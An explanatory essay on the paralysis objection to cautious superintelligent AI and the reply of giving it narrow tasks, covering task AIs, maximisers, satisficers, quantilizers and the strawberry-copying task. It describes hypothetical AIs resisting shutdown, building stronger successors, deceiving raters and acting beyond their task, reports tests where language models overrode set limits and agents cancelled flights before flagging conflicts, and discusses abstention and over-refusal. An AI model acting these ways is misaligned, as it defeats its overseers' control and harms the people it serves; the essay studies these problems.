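# Narrow tasks for superintelligent AI as a reply to the paralysis objection

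## The paralysis objection and the small-task reply

A superintelligent AI would far outperform the best human experts in nearly every field. AI safety researchers worry that such a system could carry out its instructions in ways its makers would regret, because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. One cautious design is a value-conservative AI, which abstains or asks whenever it cannot tell whether human values favour an action. The paralysis objection is that such an AI could do almost nothing important, because nearly every powerful action raises unclear questions of value.

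One answer is to give the AI only bounded, well-specified tasks that raise few such questions. The standard example is to make a cell-for-cell copy of a strawberry and do nothing else. If this small-task reply works, people could use a superintelligent system long before they agree on what is good.

### The objection

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose a value-conservative rule. They want AI systems to respect negative rights, such as the right to life, which protect people from interference. A system that is unsure whether an act is permissible should fall back on a safe default such as inaction, or ask people. How much this rule restricts a system depends on how often the system would be unsure.

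Suppose someone asks their household AI to drive to the shop for milk. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses the same errand in an argument about human ethics. A car on the road slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can decide which sperm reaches the egg. A trip that disturbs enough people's days therefore changes who is born, and some of those people will later cause fatal accidents or prevent them. The paper estimates that an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected about 700,000 days of people's lives, so a single trip carries only a risk of this. The AI cannot tell whether human values favour a trip with unknown effects on who dies, and its owner does not know either, so it does not make the trip.

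Generalised, the argument runs as follows.

1. A value-conservative AI acts only when it can tell that human values favour the action. Otherwise it abstains or asks.
2. Nearly every powerful action affects many people over a long time, and whether its effects are good on balance depends on unclear questions of value.
3. Asking people seldom settles those questions, because people disagree or do not know.
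4. So a value-conservative AI will abstain from nearly every powerful action.
5. Important results mostly require powerful actions.
6. So a value-conservative AI can do almost nothing important.

MacAskill and Mogensen derive paralysis from two beliefs common among people who think that morality is about more than outcomes: that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that reasons against harming outweigh reasons for benefiting. On these beliefs, one ought to stay at home rather than drive to the shop, because driving causes unforeseeable harms while staying at home merely allows them. They find this conclusion absurd and count it against the two beliefs taken together. The paralysis of the AI in the garage doesn't depend on either belief, because it comes from a rule that treats not knowing as a reason to stop.

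D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* comes closest to stating the objection for machines. If designers forbid any behaviour with a nonzero chance of serious harm, they forbid virtually everything, and the AI cannot act. They could instead let the AI act whenever the probability that an act is safe exceeds some threshold. But any threshold is arbitrary, and it gives no guidance when every option falls below it, as in a forced choice between a thousand deaths and human extinction. D'Alessandro also doubts that a paralysed AI would stay in service, since its owners would probably replace it with a more compliant one. If so, paralysis is a safety problem as well as a waste.

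Some theoretical work suggests that caution need not paralyse an agent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that is pessimistic about what it has not yet encountered. Its designers can make it arbitrarily likely to avoid causing any unprecedented event in a chosen class, including bad events that nobody has defined for it as bad. Yet it performs at least as well as a human mentor. The paper offers no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this type. Its guarantee is also less useful to people who want a superintelligent system to do things no mentor can, because the first cure for a disease, for example, is also an unprecedented event.

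In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which is unsure what they are. Such a machine tends towards "minimally invasive" behaviour, leaving alone features of the world whose value it does not know. Even if it knows nothing about a person's preferences, it will still take "empowering" actions, which widen that person's choices. It would probably fetch the milk, so the paralysis objection fails in some everyday cases. The objection still mostly holds when the stakes are high, because powerful actions widen some people's choices and shrink other people's, and Russell lists how a machine should weigh several people's interests among the open problems.

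### The reply

The small-task reply keeps the cautious rule and changes the task the AI is given. To see which tasks would suit, suppose doctors ask an AI to cure a patient's cancer without important side effects. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, the cure might raise the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, which probably matters very little. Or it might raise serotonin by 5 per cent and noticeably change the patient's mood, which most people would think matters a lot. The two changes look chemically similar, and an AI could forecast both perfectly without knowing which one is "important", because that depends on what people care about.

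Yudkowsky calls a category "value-laden" if an agent cannot reliably apply it without a great deal of complicated knowledge about human goals and desires. "Harm" and "poison" are both examples. Some people would call vodka a poison and others would not, and biological data alone cannot settle who is right.

The value footprint of a task is how much a system must know about human values to do the task acceptably. Multiplying two large numbers has a footprint close to zero. Curing cancer has a bigger footprint because the AI must tell tolerable side effects from intolerable ones. A task's physical scale is a poor guide to its footprint. For example, choosing a care home for somebody's mother changes very little physically but requires a lot of knowledge about what she and her family want.

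The side effects of an order also depend on its wording. Yudkowsky suggests telling the AI to cure the cancer with as few side effects of any kind as possible, and to check the remaining ones with its operator. The AI then needs a general measure of change, which researchers call an impact measure, and the operator makes the judgement about serotonin. "Any change" covers far more than "any change that people would mind", but it may be much easier to describe, just as "every possible book" is a shorter description than the full text of one book.

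With these terms the reply comes down to three premises:

1. Useful tasks with a small value footprint exist.
2. People can specify such tasks without a full theory of human values.
3. People can hold a system strong enough to do such a task to that task.

The small-task reply depends on how useful the task must be. Pocket calculators raise almost no questions of value, but nobody offers them as an answer to the objection, which was about important actions. Yudkowsky says the task should be pivotal, by which he means powerful enough to stop later, less careful AI projects from destroying the world. The more a task must achieve, the harder it is to believe that it raises few questions of value.

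### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts advanced AI systems by how they take direction. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own judgement to pursue goals that may lie far in the future. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom sees little difference between genies and sovereigns, and thinks that a system of any one type could more or less imitate the others. The difference between the types is how people try to keep control.

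The small-task reply requires a genie, which Yudkowsky calls a task AI. The article *Task-directed AGI* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a task AI as a system that follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work across many domains.) The article gives four reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign.

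A task AI can consult its users before and during a task, but this helps only if it recognises that something is ambiguous. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of a set of photographs in which every camouflaged tank appears on a sunny day and every empty forest on a cloudy one. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "bright images" would all distinguish the two groups of photographs. An ordinary learner might settle on brightness because it is simplest, whereas a safe system would notice the ambiguity and ask its users which one they meant.

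*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably AI agents, meaning language models that operate software tools on a user's behalf, hold back when they should and act otherwise. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but the other has a single alteration, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always refuses gets no pair right, so the test penalises paralysis as well as recklessness. The best of 17 models available in the spring of 2026 got 59.5 per cent of pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the cases that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1 per cent of those that called for restraint. No model got more than 53.3 per cent of pairs right on ambiguous actions. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before flagging that the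 rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

These agents err towards acting, so paralysis is not their main problem. Skill at the tasks also did not predict skill at abstaining, which is evidence against expecting greater capability to bring restraint. Most of the alterations concerned faulty instructions, evidence or tools, but a value-conservative AI would have to notice something subtler, that a clear instruction may be of uncertain worth. *Superintelligence 15* raises a further limit of consultation. A genie could describe its plan before acting, but if it does not know where it is wrong about its user's values, it will not know which details to mention.

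The next reason is that a task AI needs only as much capability as its tasks demand, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Designers could therefore cap a task AI's abilities, at least in principle. Tasks also end, and once one is complete, further effort should gain the AI nothing. According to Arbital, the advantage disappears if the AI's preference for the outcome keeps rising as it works harder.

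The remaining reason is that a task may be simpler to describe than the whole of human value. It is hard to explain to an AI what counts as safely curing cancer, but perhaps less hard than explaining everything that makes the world go well. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes this in the comments under the article. He sees little hope of formulating an order like "do no harm" without a system that predicts what the user would call a harm. Such a system could also predict which orders the user would give, and he expects its mistakes to be mostly harmless. Insisting on real orders would then add little safety and impose a great burden, because people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision.

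Yudkowsky answers that some parts of what people want are much easier to learn than others. A cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky gave a probability of more than one half that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a genie. He also allowed that almost all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify at all, in which case a smaller task would make the problem hardly any easier. Even on the more hopeful view, Arbital describes going from a sovereign to a task AI as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

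Yudkowsky concedes that task AIs have one clear disadvantage. Their users face temptation for as long as they give orders, while the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during development. If an AI has a small value footprint, the large questions of value are left to whoever controls it, and that person may be selfish or wrong.

### Four things that can be narrow

"Narrow" can describe the goal, the permitted means, the system's knowledge and skill, or how it can interact with the world. A narrow goal, such as copying one strawberry, is limited in space, time and effort, but it might not restrict how the AI achieves it.

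Limiting how the AI does a task fills part of that gap. *conservative concept* considers an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its trainers show it five burritos and five other objects, and it learns a fairly simple rule that counts as few things as possible as burritos. The hope is that this rule excludes a poisoned burrito even though nobody thought to include one among the bad examples. The AI also plans cautiously. It buys ingredients and cooks them because people usually make burritos that way, and if it sees a strong reason to use nanomachines instead, it flags that step for the user to check. But a powerful optimiser may search for dangerous options that still count as conventional.

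Designers can also restrict what a system knows and can do. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", which understands the material world deeply but models human minds in very limited ways or not at all. Such a system would be poorly equipped to manipulate its operators. A more familiar example is a program that can only predict protein structures. Some researchers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from otherwise general models. An oracle may know a great deal but can affect the world only through its answers. A theorem prover whose output goes straight to a proof checker has an even narrower output channel.

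A system can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in all the others. A general agent ordered to copy a strawberry has a narrow goal but keeps all its skills. The narrow goal protects people only to the extent that the agent pursues that goal and nothing else, whereas a protein predictor could do little else even if it went wrong.

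## Filling a cauldron and the problem of stopping

A task AI has a reason to stop only if further effort gains it nothing, so Yudkowsky includes a limit on effort in his definition of a task. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, because the goal covers every paperclip anywhere at any time, and more effort always produces more of them. Filling one cauldron with water is surprisingly hard to write down as a task, even though it looks like one.

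### A broomstick that is never quite sure

In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice story, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron. The broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods. When Mickey tries to destroy it, it repairs itself and makes helpers that pour in more water.

Yudkowsky treats the broomstick as an AI with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The score is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal concerns one cauldron and has a deadline. A few buckets of water should be enough to get the top score, and an overflowing cauldron scores no better than a full one.

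Suppose the broomstick is a maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score. If *p* is the probability that the cauldron is full, the expected score is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The broomstick's camera shows a full cauldron, but the camera may be faulty or the broomstick's memory may be corrupt. A sensible reasoner never gives a claim about the world a probability of exactly 1, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule. So *p* stays below 1, and another bucket might raise it.

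Say that the broomstick is 99 per cent sure after filling the cauldron once, and that each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt.

| Extra buckets | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the last bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 0.99999999 | 0.00000001 |

After *n* extra buckets the probability is 1 − 0.01/2ⁿ, and the last bucket has added 0.01/2ⁿ. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero. The score doesn't penalize a wet floor or wasted effort, so the broomstick will fetch another bucket even for a gain of one in a hundred million. The halving only makes the arithmetic easy, and the broomstick would keep pouring at any other rate as long as each bucket helped at all.

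The deadline doesn't help much, because it only sets when the cauldron has to be full. The broomstick can put any amount of effort into the task before then, and nothing that happens afterwards affects its score. The same arithmetic gives it a reason to resist Mickey. If he destroys it after the third extra bucket, the probability stays at 0.99875, but if it survives, it can raise that probability further.

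One could penalise the broomstick for effort. With a penalty of 0.001 points per bucket, it would stop after the third extra bucket, because the fourth would gain only 0.000625. But it could still look for ways to raise the probability that the cauldron is full without using buckets, such as bolting the door so that nobody can tip the cauldron over. The penalty would have to cover every kind of effort, and Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues say in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that it is not yet clear how to measure how hard a system is optimising. Their example is an AI told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips, which uses every resource it has to make sure that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults.

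### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the broomstick reaches an expected score of 0.99 by filling the cauldron once and has no reason to do more. Extra buckets would still raise the probability that the cauldron is full, but an increase from 0.99 to 0.995 makes no difference to the agent. Arbital tentatively accepts this version as a real task, since there is no endless series of plans, each better than the last and requiring more effort.

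Somebody has to choose the threshold. On the figures above, a broomstick that must be 99.99999 per cent sure would need 17 extra buckets, so a demanding threshold can also flood the workshop. The right threshold depends on how bad a failure would be, which is a question of value, though a fairly easy one when the task is to fill a cauldron.

The larger weakness is that the threshold only rules out plans that are too unreliable. Flooding the workshop has a probability well above 0.95 of filling the cauldron, so a satisficer may accept that plan as well. The satisficer could also fill the cauldron neatly and destroy the world after 1 pm. It may carry out whichever acceptable plan it finds first. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically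 possible, and that plan would meet the threshold. Bostrom, who has suggested satisficing as a design for AI, acknowledges the flaw.

A satisficer may also rewrite itself as a maximiser or build one, since either is a very reliable way to fill a cauldron. Arbital therefore calls satisficing reflectively unstable, meaning that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming another kind of agent.

Even if the system's main goal is bounded, the goals of its parts may not be. Suppose the broomstick contains a routine that improves its memory efficiency "as far as possible". An hour after the cauldron is full, that routine could still use more computing power. A routine that estimates the water level as accurately as possible would have the same problem, because another measurement can always improve the estimate slightly. Every subprocess therefore needs its own stopping point. A real system has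 many subprocesses to check, and one open-ended routine is enough to bring back the pressure to keep going that the threshold removed.

Mild optimisation is the general problem of building an AI that does a job pretty well and then stops. Arbital sets two conditions for a solution. The AI must not try so hard that it hunts down every loophole in its instructions, and it must not approve of building other agents that try harder. A penalty for side effects does not meet these conditions by itself, since an AI could also try too hard to keep the penalty low, for instance by going to great lengths to stop bystanders noticing the AI.

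Many existing systems are mild because they are weak. Game designers also limit how far ahead a chess program can search so that people enjoy playing against it. Taylor and colleagues expect weakness to become a less reliable safeguard as AI systems improve.

### Choosing from what people would do

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a more precise form of mild optimisation in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her proposed agent, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. *When to use quantilization* defines the procedure: the agent sorts these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random, weighted by their base probabilities. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes the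 result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

Suppose people might fill the cauldron in any of 10,000 equally likely ways, one of which floods the workshop. Flooding gives the highest probability of a full cauldron, so a maximiser always picks it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the best 100 ways, so on average it floods the workshop once in 100 attempts. That is 100 times as often as a person would, but far less often than the maximiser.

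The general guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of an action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 be its true cost, which the designers may not know.

1. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of *q*.
2. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by *q*. It gives all other actions a probability of zero.
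3. So it never takes any action with a probability greater than γ(*a*)/*q*.
4. Its expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of probability times cost. This is at most the sum of (γ(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*), which equals 1/*q* times the expected cost of the base.

Suppose an action drawn from the base causes a catastrophe once in 10 million times. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 then causes a catastrophe at most once in 100,000 times. The risk reaches that limit only if all the catastrophic actions are among the best-scoring 1 per cent. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser and the guarantee disappears. At *q* = 1, it copies the base.

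The designers do not need to define a catastrophe. They need only be confident that people's ordinary actions seldom cause one. This is an advantage for the small-task reply because the designers can do without a full theory of human values. *Explained simply quantilizers* puts most weight on a related theorem of Taylor's, that no other rule does better than quantilizing if the designers know nothing about the true cost except that its expected size under the base is limited.

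According to the same explainer, sampling *N* actions from the base and taking the best is simpler and works almost as well. With *N* = 100, the chance that the samples include a particular bad action is at most 100 times its base probability, so the same hundredfold limit applies to the chance of taking it.

A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser. People almost never fill a cauldron by creating a superhuman optimiser, so the base gives that action a tiny probability, which the quantilizer can raise at most a hundredfold. In a medical example from MIRI, an AI told to reduce cancer rates might do so by giving people another disease that kills them first. If the base gives this action a very low probability, a quantilizer is unlikely to take it, even if its designers accidentally wrote a goal that rewards it.

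### What the base leaves out

The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the base, so the base has to be safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the method to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is probably fine, even though nobody has inspected the apples. But the designers still have to estimate how common bad actions are in the base and decide how much risk to accept. Cautious trials may not reveal this, because some failures appear only when a system optimises strongly.

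The guarantee's usefulness also depends heavily on which harms they count. If they count every unforeseen death caused by an ordinary errand, as in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument about driving to the shop, the baseline harm is no longer small, and a hundred times that harm is worse. The guarantee is more useful for disasters that ordinary behaviour almost never causes.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a catastrophe requires two particular choices in a row, and people make both once in 10 million times. A quantilizer that samples again at each step could be up to 100 times as likely as a person to make each choice, so its risk could be up to 10,000 times higher, or 1 in 1,000. If a catastrophe equally rare among people required three choices, this upper bound would rise to 1 in 10. With four, it would exceed 1 and so place no limit on the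 risk. Sampling one complete plan at the start limits the increase to a factor of 100.

The most serious problem is with hard tasks. Taylor and colleagues say it is difficult to find a base that is safe to sample at random and whose best 1 per cent of actions will probably solve the problem. For example, nobody knows how to duplicate a strawberry cell by cell, so a list of things people would ordinarily do may contain no way to do it, in which case choosing the best item on the list wouldn't help.

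If the base does contain solutions, the strength of the guarantee depends on how rare they are compared with catastrophes. Suppose a fraction *s* of the base actions solve the task. For the quantilizer to succeed reliably, *q* can be no larger than about *s*, so its guaranteed limit on risk is no better than the base risk divided by *s*. If skilled people manage a task once in 1,000 attempts and cause a catastrophe once in 10 million, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If they would manage it only once in a billion attempts, the formula gives a limit of 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A quantilizer can therefore improve somewhat on what people can already do, but its guarantee becomes useless well before tasks are hard enough to need a superintelligent system.

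The designers could split a hard task into steps that people could plausibly take. This would make solutions to each step more common, but if the system samples afresh at every step, the risks can multiply as described above. Taylor also suggests what MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designers require low impact only within a restricted domain and let the system have larger effects elsewhere. The system might then gain much of the benefit of maximising without a proportional increase in harm. But the designers have to know in advance which domain needs protection, and that requires some of the knowledge about values that the small-task reply was meant to make unnecessary.

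They could also choose a more capable base, perhaps a model trained on the work of experts. Such a base would contain more solutions, but people would have less experience of how often its actions go wrong. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to an advocate of risk-averse AI in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### Language models with a target to hold

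The cauldron's score sets no upper limit on the water. If the broomstick scored 1 only when the cauldron was between 90 and 100 per cent full, it would stop pouring once another bucket was more likely to spoil the result than improve it. A maximiser might still keep measuring the water level, because it could never be certain of that either.

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, recommends two-sided goals like this in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*. He models them on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar near a set level. Too much of a quantity is harmful, even if it is the one the agent is trying to protect. Any helper the agent creates should respect the same limits.

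*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold such a target. Each model was told that it was an agent in a simulation with an internal quantity to regulate. At every step, the model received the current level and chose how many potatoes to eat. Eating raised the level, and random fluctuations moved it up or down by several units. Deviations from the target beyond a small margin, in either direction, reduced the reward, which the model received after each step. If the level was too high, the correct choice was to eat nothing. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each completed ten trials of 100 steps.

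Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to regulate, but when they had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they repeatedly drove one of them far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to 100 for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume the second resource and finished 227 units above the target. In the most extreme published case, it started to overconsume at step 8, and from step 31 its consumption rose by about five units at nearly every step. It ended with one quantity 10,978 units above the target and the other only 3 units above.

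This looks like the flooded workshop, but the cause must be different, because each extra bucket raises the broomstick's expected score, whereas each extra unit lowered the model's reward. The model was not maximising the score its instructions told it to optimise. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers, or that its training may have left it with a tendency to maximise when it is unsure. They also suggest that training that simply adds rewards together could teach a model to neglect one objective in favour of another. The steady rise of five units a step fits the first explanation well, since a text predictor might continue a number sequence, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

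The researchers also tried a task with no fixed target. The model could harvest up to ten units a step, divided between two resources. Each additional unit of a resource earned a smaller reward, so a balanced harvest was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested only the first resource from step 11 on and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Performance improved when the researchers added a sentence recommending balance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such trial with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

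*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety* reports no overall failure rates, and its published examples are a selection of clear failures, so it is harder to tell how often such failures occur. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures begin at different steps and affect different quantities. Some trials went well to the end, but once a model had started to run away, it usually did not recover, even though it still had plenty of room in its context window.

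Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these trials may be a poor guide to how often current systems would fail. But they show that a model can understand a limit, follow it for dozens of steps and then ignore it, which a short test would miss. If designers can measure the quantity being limited, an ordinary program could enforce the limit, for example by refusing every order for potatoes while the level is above 100. Such a check would be harder to build for a task whose limits nobody can express as a number.

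## Duplicating a strawberry and doing nothing else

In the strawberry task, an AI must put two strawberries, identical to each other at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a particular plate and then do nothing else. A technician could count the strawberries and compare their cells, but it is much less clear how anyone would measure whether the AI had done nothing else.

### How the task took shape

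Yudkowsky began with easier tasks than duplicating a strawberry. In *Goal-concept identification* (2016), he considers how to tell an AI to bring someone a real strawberry rather than a plastic one. He sets aside the danger that the AI will mug a passer-by for it, because the only problem at this stage is getting the AI to understand what to fetch. In his Stanford talk *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), he also considers safety. He asks whether people who could write down the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate".

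A small child can move a strawberry, so that task does not require a superintelligent system. By 2018 Yudkowsky had made the task hard. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a podcast transcript, he asks for two strawberries that match cell for cell. He picked this task because it is clearly physically possible but would require an AI to invent sophisticated biotechnology. It also does not sound like a deep moral question, yet he thinks that getting the strawberries onto the plate without destroying the universe is already 90 per cent of the work of alignment, if not 99.

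An AI might build other superintelligent systems to help, stop people from switching it off, or put giant fortresses around the strawberries. Like the broomstick's extra buckets, but on a larger scale, each of these slightly raises the probability of success. Yudkowsky thinks a deeper problem is that nobody knows how to make a sufficiently advanced AI pursue a chosen goal at all. He compares AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them hundreds of other goals instead of that one.

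In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares explains what each part of the task tests. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells requires a capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its designers have shown they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is probably corrigible, meaning it lets its operators stop, correct or change it. Soares allows for one other explanation, that the AI has learned a delicate human sense of what counts as inaction.

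The task is hard because a single system has to both duplicate the strawberry and do nothing else. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A superintelligent system could presumably find some way to copy a strawberry, and a pocket calculator already meets the second requirement.

### What the copying would take

Two strawberries are identical at the cellular level if they have the same types of cell in the same places, even if the molecules inside the cells differ. Cellular identity is not a standard scientific concept, so someone would have to decide how closely two cells must match. That choice is mostly technical and adds little to the task's value footprint.

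A strawberry of 15 cubic centimetres would contain about 15 million cells if each were a tenth of a millimetre wide. If a machine printed copies cell by cell and placed each cell correctly 99.9999 per cent of the time, every copy would still have about 15 mistakes.

Yudkowsky seems to have had something like such a printer in mind, or even more exotic technology. But the task may also break down into many ordinary laboratory problems. One proposed route is to grow the two strawberries under such tight control that they come out the same:

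1. Obtain two fertilised ovules with the same genes and nearly the same physical form, for example by crossing two completely inbred parents.
2. Grow them into fruit without a parent plant. Biologists have grown tomato ovaries in culture, but strawberries would need a lot of new work.
3. Cut the strawberry's genome down to the minimum, and perhaps alter the cells so that they divide only in response to a trigger such as light.
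4. Keep the growing fruit in the dark, at a constant temperature and in microgravity, and supply the growth hormone auxin from outside.
5. Repeat the process and correct it until two strawberries match.

Somebody would also have to look after the plate for several decades.

Small differences grow as cells divide. A single cell needs about 24 doublings to become 15 million cells, and an error in an early cell can affect all its descendants. A fixed recipe would therefore probably fail. The researchers would have to watch the cells as they divided and keep correcting their size, shape and orientation, perhaps with light aimed at precise points inside the fruit. Some of these ideas would surely not work, and the researchers would have to find others. One guess is that a thousand people could finish the job in a hundred years.

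If that is roughly right, the task requires an enormous amount of work but no idea beyond human reach. People could check the steps one at a time, and weaker systems might be able to do many of them. This would support the small-task reply, but the work would take a century. Much of the danger comes from the short deadline, because an AI given one year would have to look for shortcuts, and people might not understand those well enough to check them.

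### The safe-but-useless trade-off

Yudkowsky wants results quickly, for reasons he gives in *AGI Ruin*, a list of obstacles to alignment that MIRI hosts. He argues that when people propose using AI only for some task that seems safe, the task usually fails in one of two ways. Either it requires thinking so powerful that the system is no longer "passively safe", meaning safe because it is weak, as a sponge is, or it does nothing to stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off.

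Yudkowsky concludes that the first developers must use their AI for something pivotal. His usual example is burning every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, partly because the nanomachines would have to hunt for chips in a very complicated open environment, and offers it only as a slight overestimate of the power required. He also argues that no pivotal task is weak enough to be passively safe, since people could otherwise find a way to do it now. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), thinks that copying the strawberry resembles a pivotal task in both difficulty and kind. The engineering may be similar, but copying a strawberry raises far fewer questions of value. Burning other people's chips raises the question of who has the right to do so, and Yudkowsky admits that every known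 pivotal task is politically unacceptable. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, objects that the plan amounts to taking over the world without killing anyone, and leaves flawed people in charge of a superintelligent system. An AI that copied a strawberry and stopped would show that people can control a powerful system, but not that a pivotal task can raise so few questions of value.

The trade-off is harshest for those who accept that several developers will soon be able to destroy the world. To answer the paralysis objection, a task only has to produce important results, and a cure for a disease would be important even if it stopped no rival developer. Yudkowsky would answer that the cure is worth little if everyone dies six months later. Some of the trade-off remains even without the premise about several developers, because people most want a superintelligent system for work they cannot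 do themselves, which is also the hardest work to check.

### Is one strawberry simpler than all human values?

The small-task reply assumes that people can specify a strawberry task more easily than everything they care about. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, disputes this in the same comments. The designers want a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, and she thinks the words "undesirable side effects" hide a lot of complexity. To rule out every undesirable effect, the designers have to say what is undesirable, which means specifying much of human values.

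Kosoy would rather have the AI work out people's values from the people themselves. She considers "the utility function of a given agent" a natural concept that should have a fairly short mathematical definition. The values may be very complicated, but the definition does not have to list them. She therefore suspects that aligning an AI with human values as a whole may be easier than aligning it with the strawberry task.

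Yudkowsky's own proposal for a sovereign's goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He answers Kosoy that nobody would need CEV if people had a utility function and knew what it was. The hard part is extracting what people want, because developers have to gather their data about human preferences while the AI is still weak enough to be safe, but a much more intelligent system will face options that those data do not cover. No sensor can measure what people really want either, since the system could fool the people who rate its behaviour, or take them apart. Yudkowsky expects this to be far more difficult than using the same limited data to train the system to be corrigible.

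Kosoy believes that her own design, PreDCA, can deal with both difficulties. It reasons as follows:

1. The physical universe was already running certain programs before anyone switched on the AI.
2. Some of those programs are agents, and agents have approximately well-defined utility functions.
3. The agents that matter are those that could have prevented anyone from switching on the AI. These include its makers.

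The AI cannot change which programs were running earlier, so it cannot make its goal easier by deceiving or dismantling people. A program also contains more information than a record of past choices, because it determines what the agent would do in situations it has never faced. Kosoy acknowledges that it is hard to define which programs are "running" and which are agents, though she thinks her mathematical framework can do it to a first approximation.

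PreDCA gives a clear answer to the worry about tampering. It is less convincing about new situations, because people contradict themselves and change their minds. An AI that knew exactly how someone would behave would still have to decide which of their choices reflected their values and which were mistakes.

Bensinger concedes that Kosoy may be right about which goal is harder to specify. His main argument for task AI is that once people know how to build AGI, he expects them to have only a few months or years before someone destroys the world with it. He does not believe that anyone could get CEV working in that time. Kosoy hopes that researchers will work out much of the theory of alignment before anyone can build AGI, in which case less would depend on that period.

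They also disagree about what happens if the developers get things nearly right. Bensinger fears that a rushed CEV system that is 95 per cent correct could cause suffering on a vast scale, and thinks a strawberry system that does not model its operators is less likely to. Kosoy can imagine an AI that learns that people do not want to die and so preserves them forever in complete sensory deprivation, but she thinks such outcomes unlikely. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, points out that the result depends on what "95 per cent correct" means. If an estimate of human values is off by 5 per cent everywhere, the result would be within 5 per cent of the best possible one, but an estimate that is wildly wrong in 5 per cent of situations could be disastrous, especially if it rates some of them far too highly, because a strong optimiser would seek those out.

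Wentworth also doubts that designers can define low impact without a lot of information about values. They have to tell the AI which changes to the world matter, and even which things in its surroundings are the operators it should obey. The AI cannot literally do "nothing else", because the atoms in the strawberries have to come from somewhere, the computers give off heat, and no action can be completely undone.

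On a looser reading, people would put all the materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and the AI would have to make the strawberries without a large effect on the world outside. But "large" is as value-laden as "important", because a leak of nerve gas may involve no more matter than a leak of warm air and still do far more harm.

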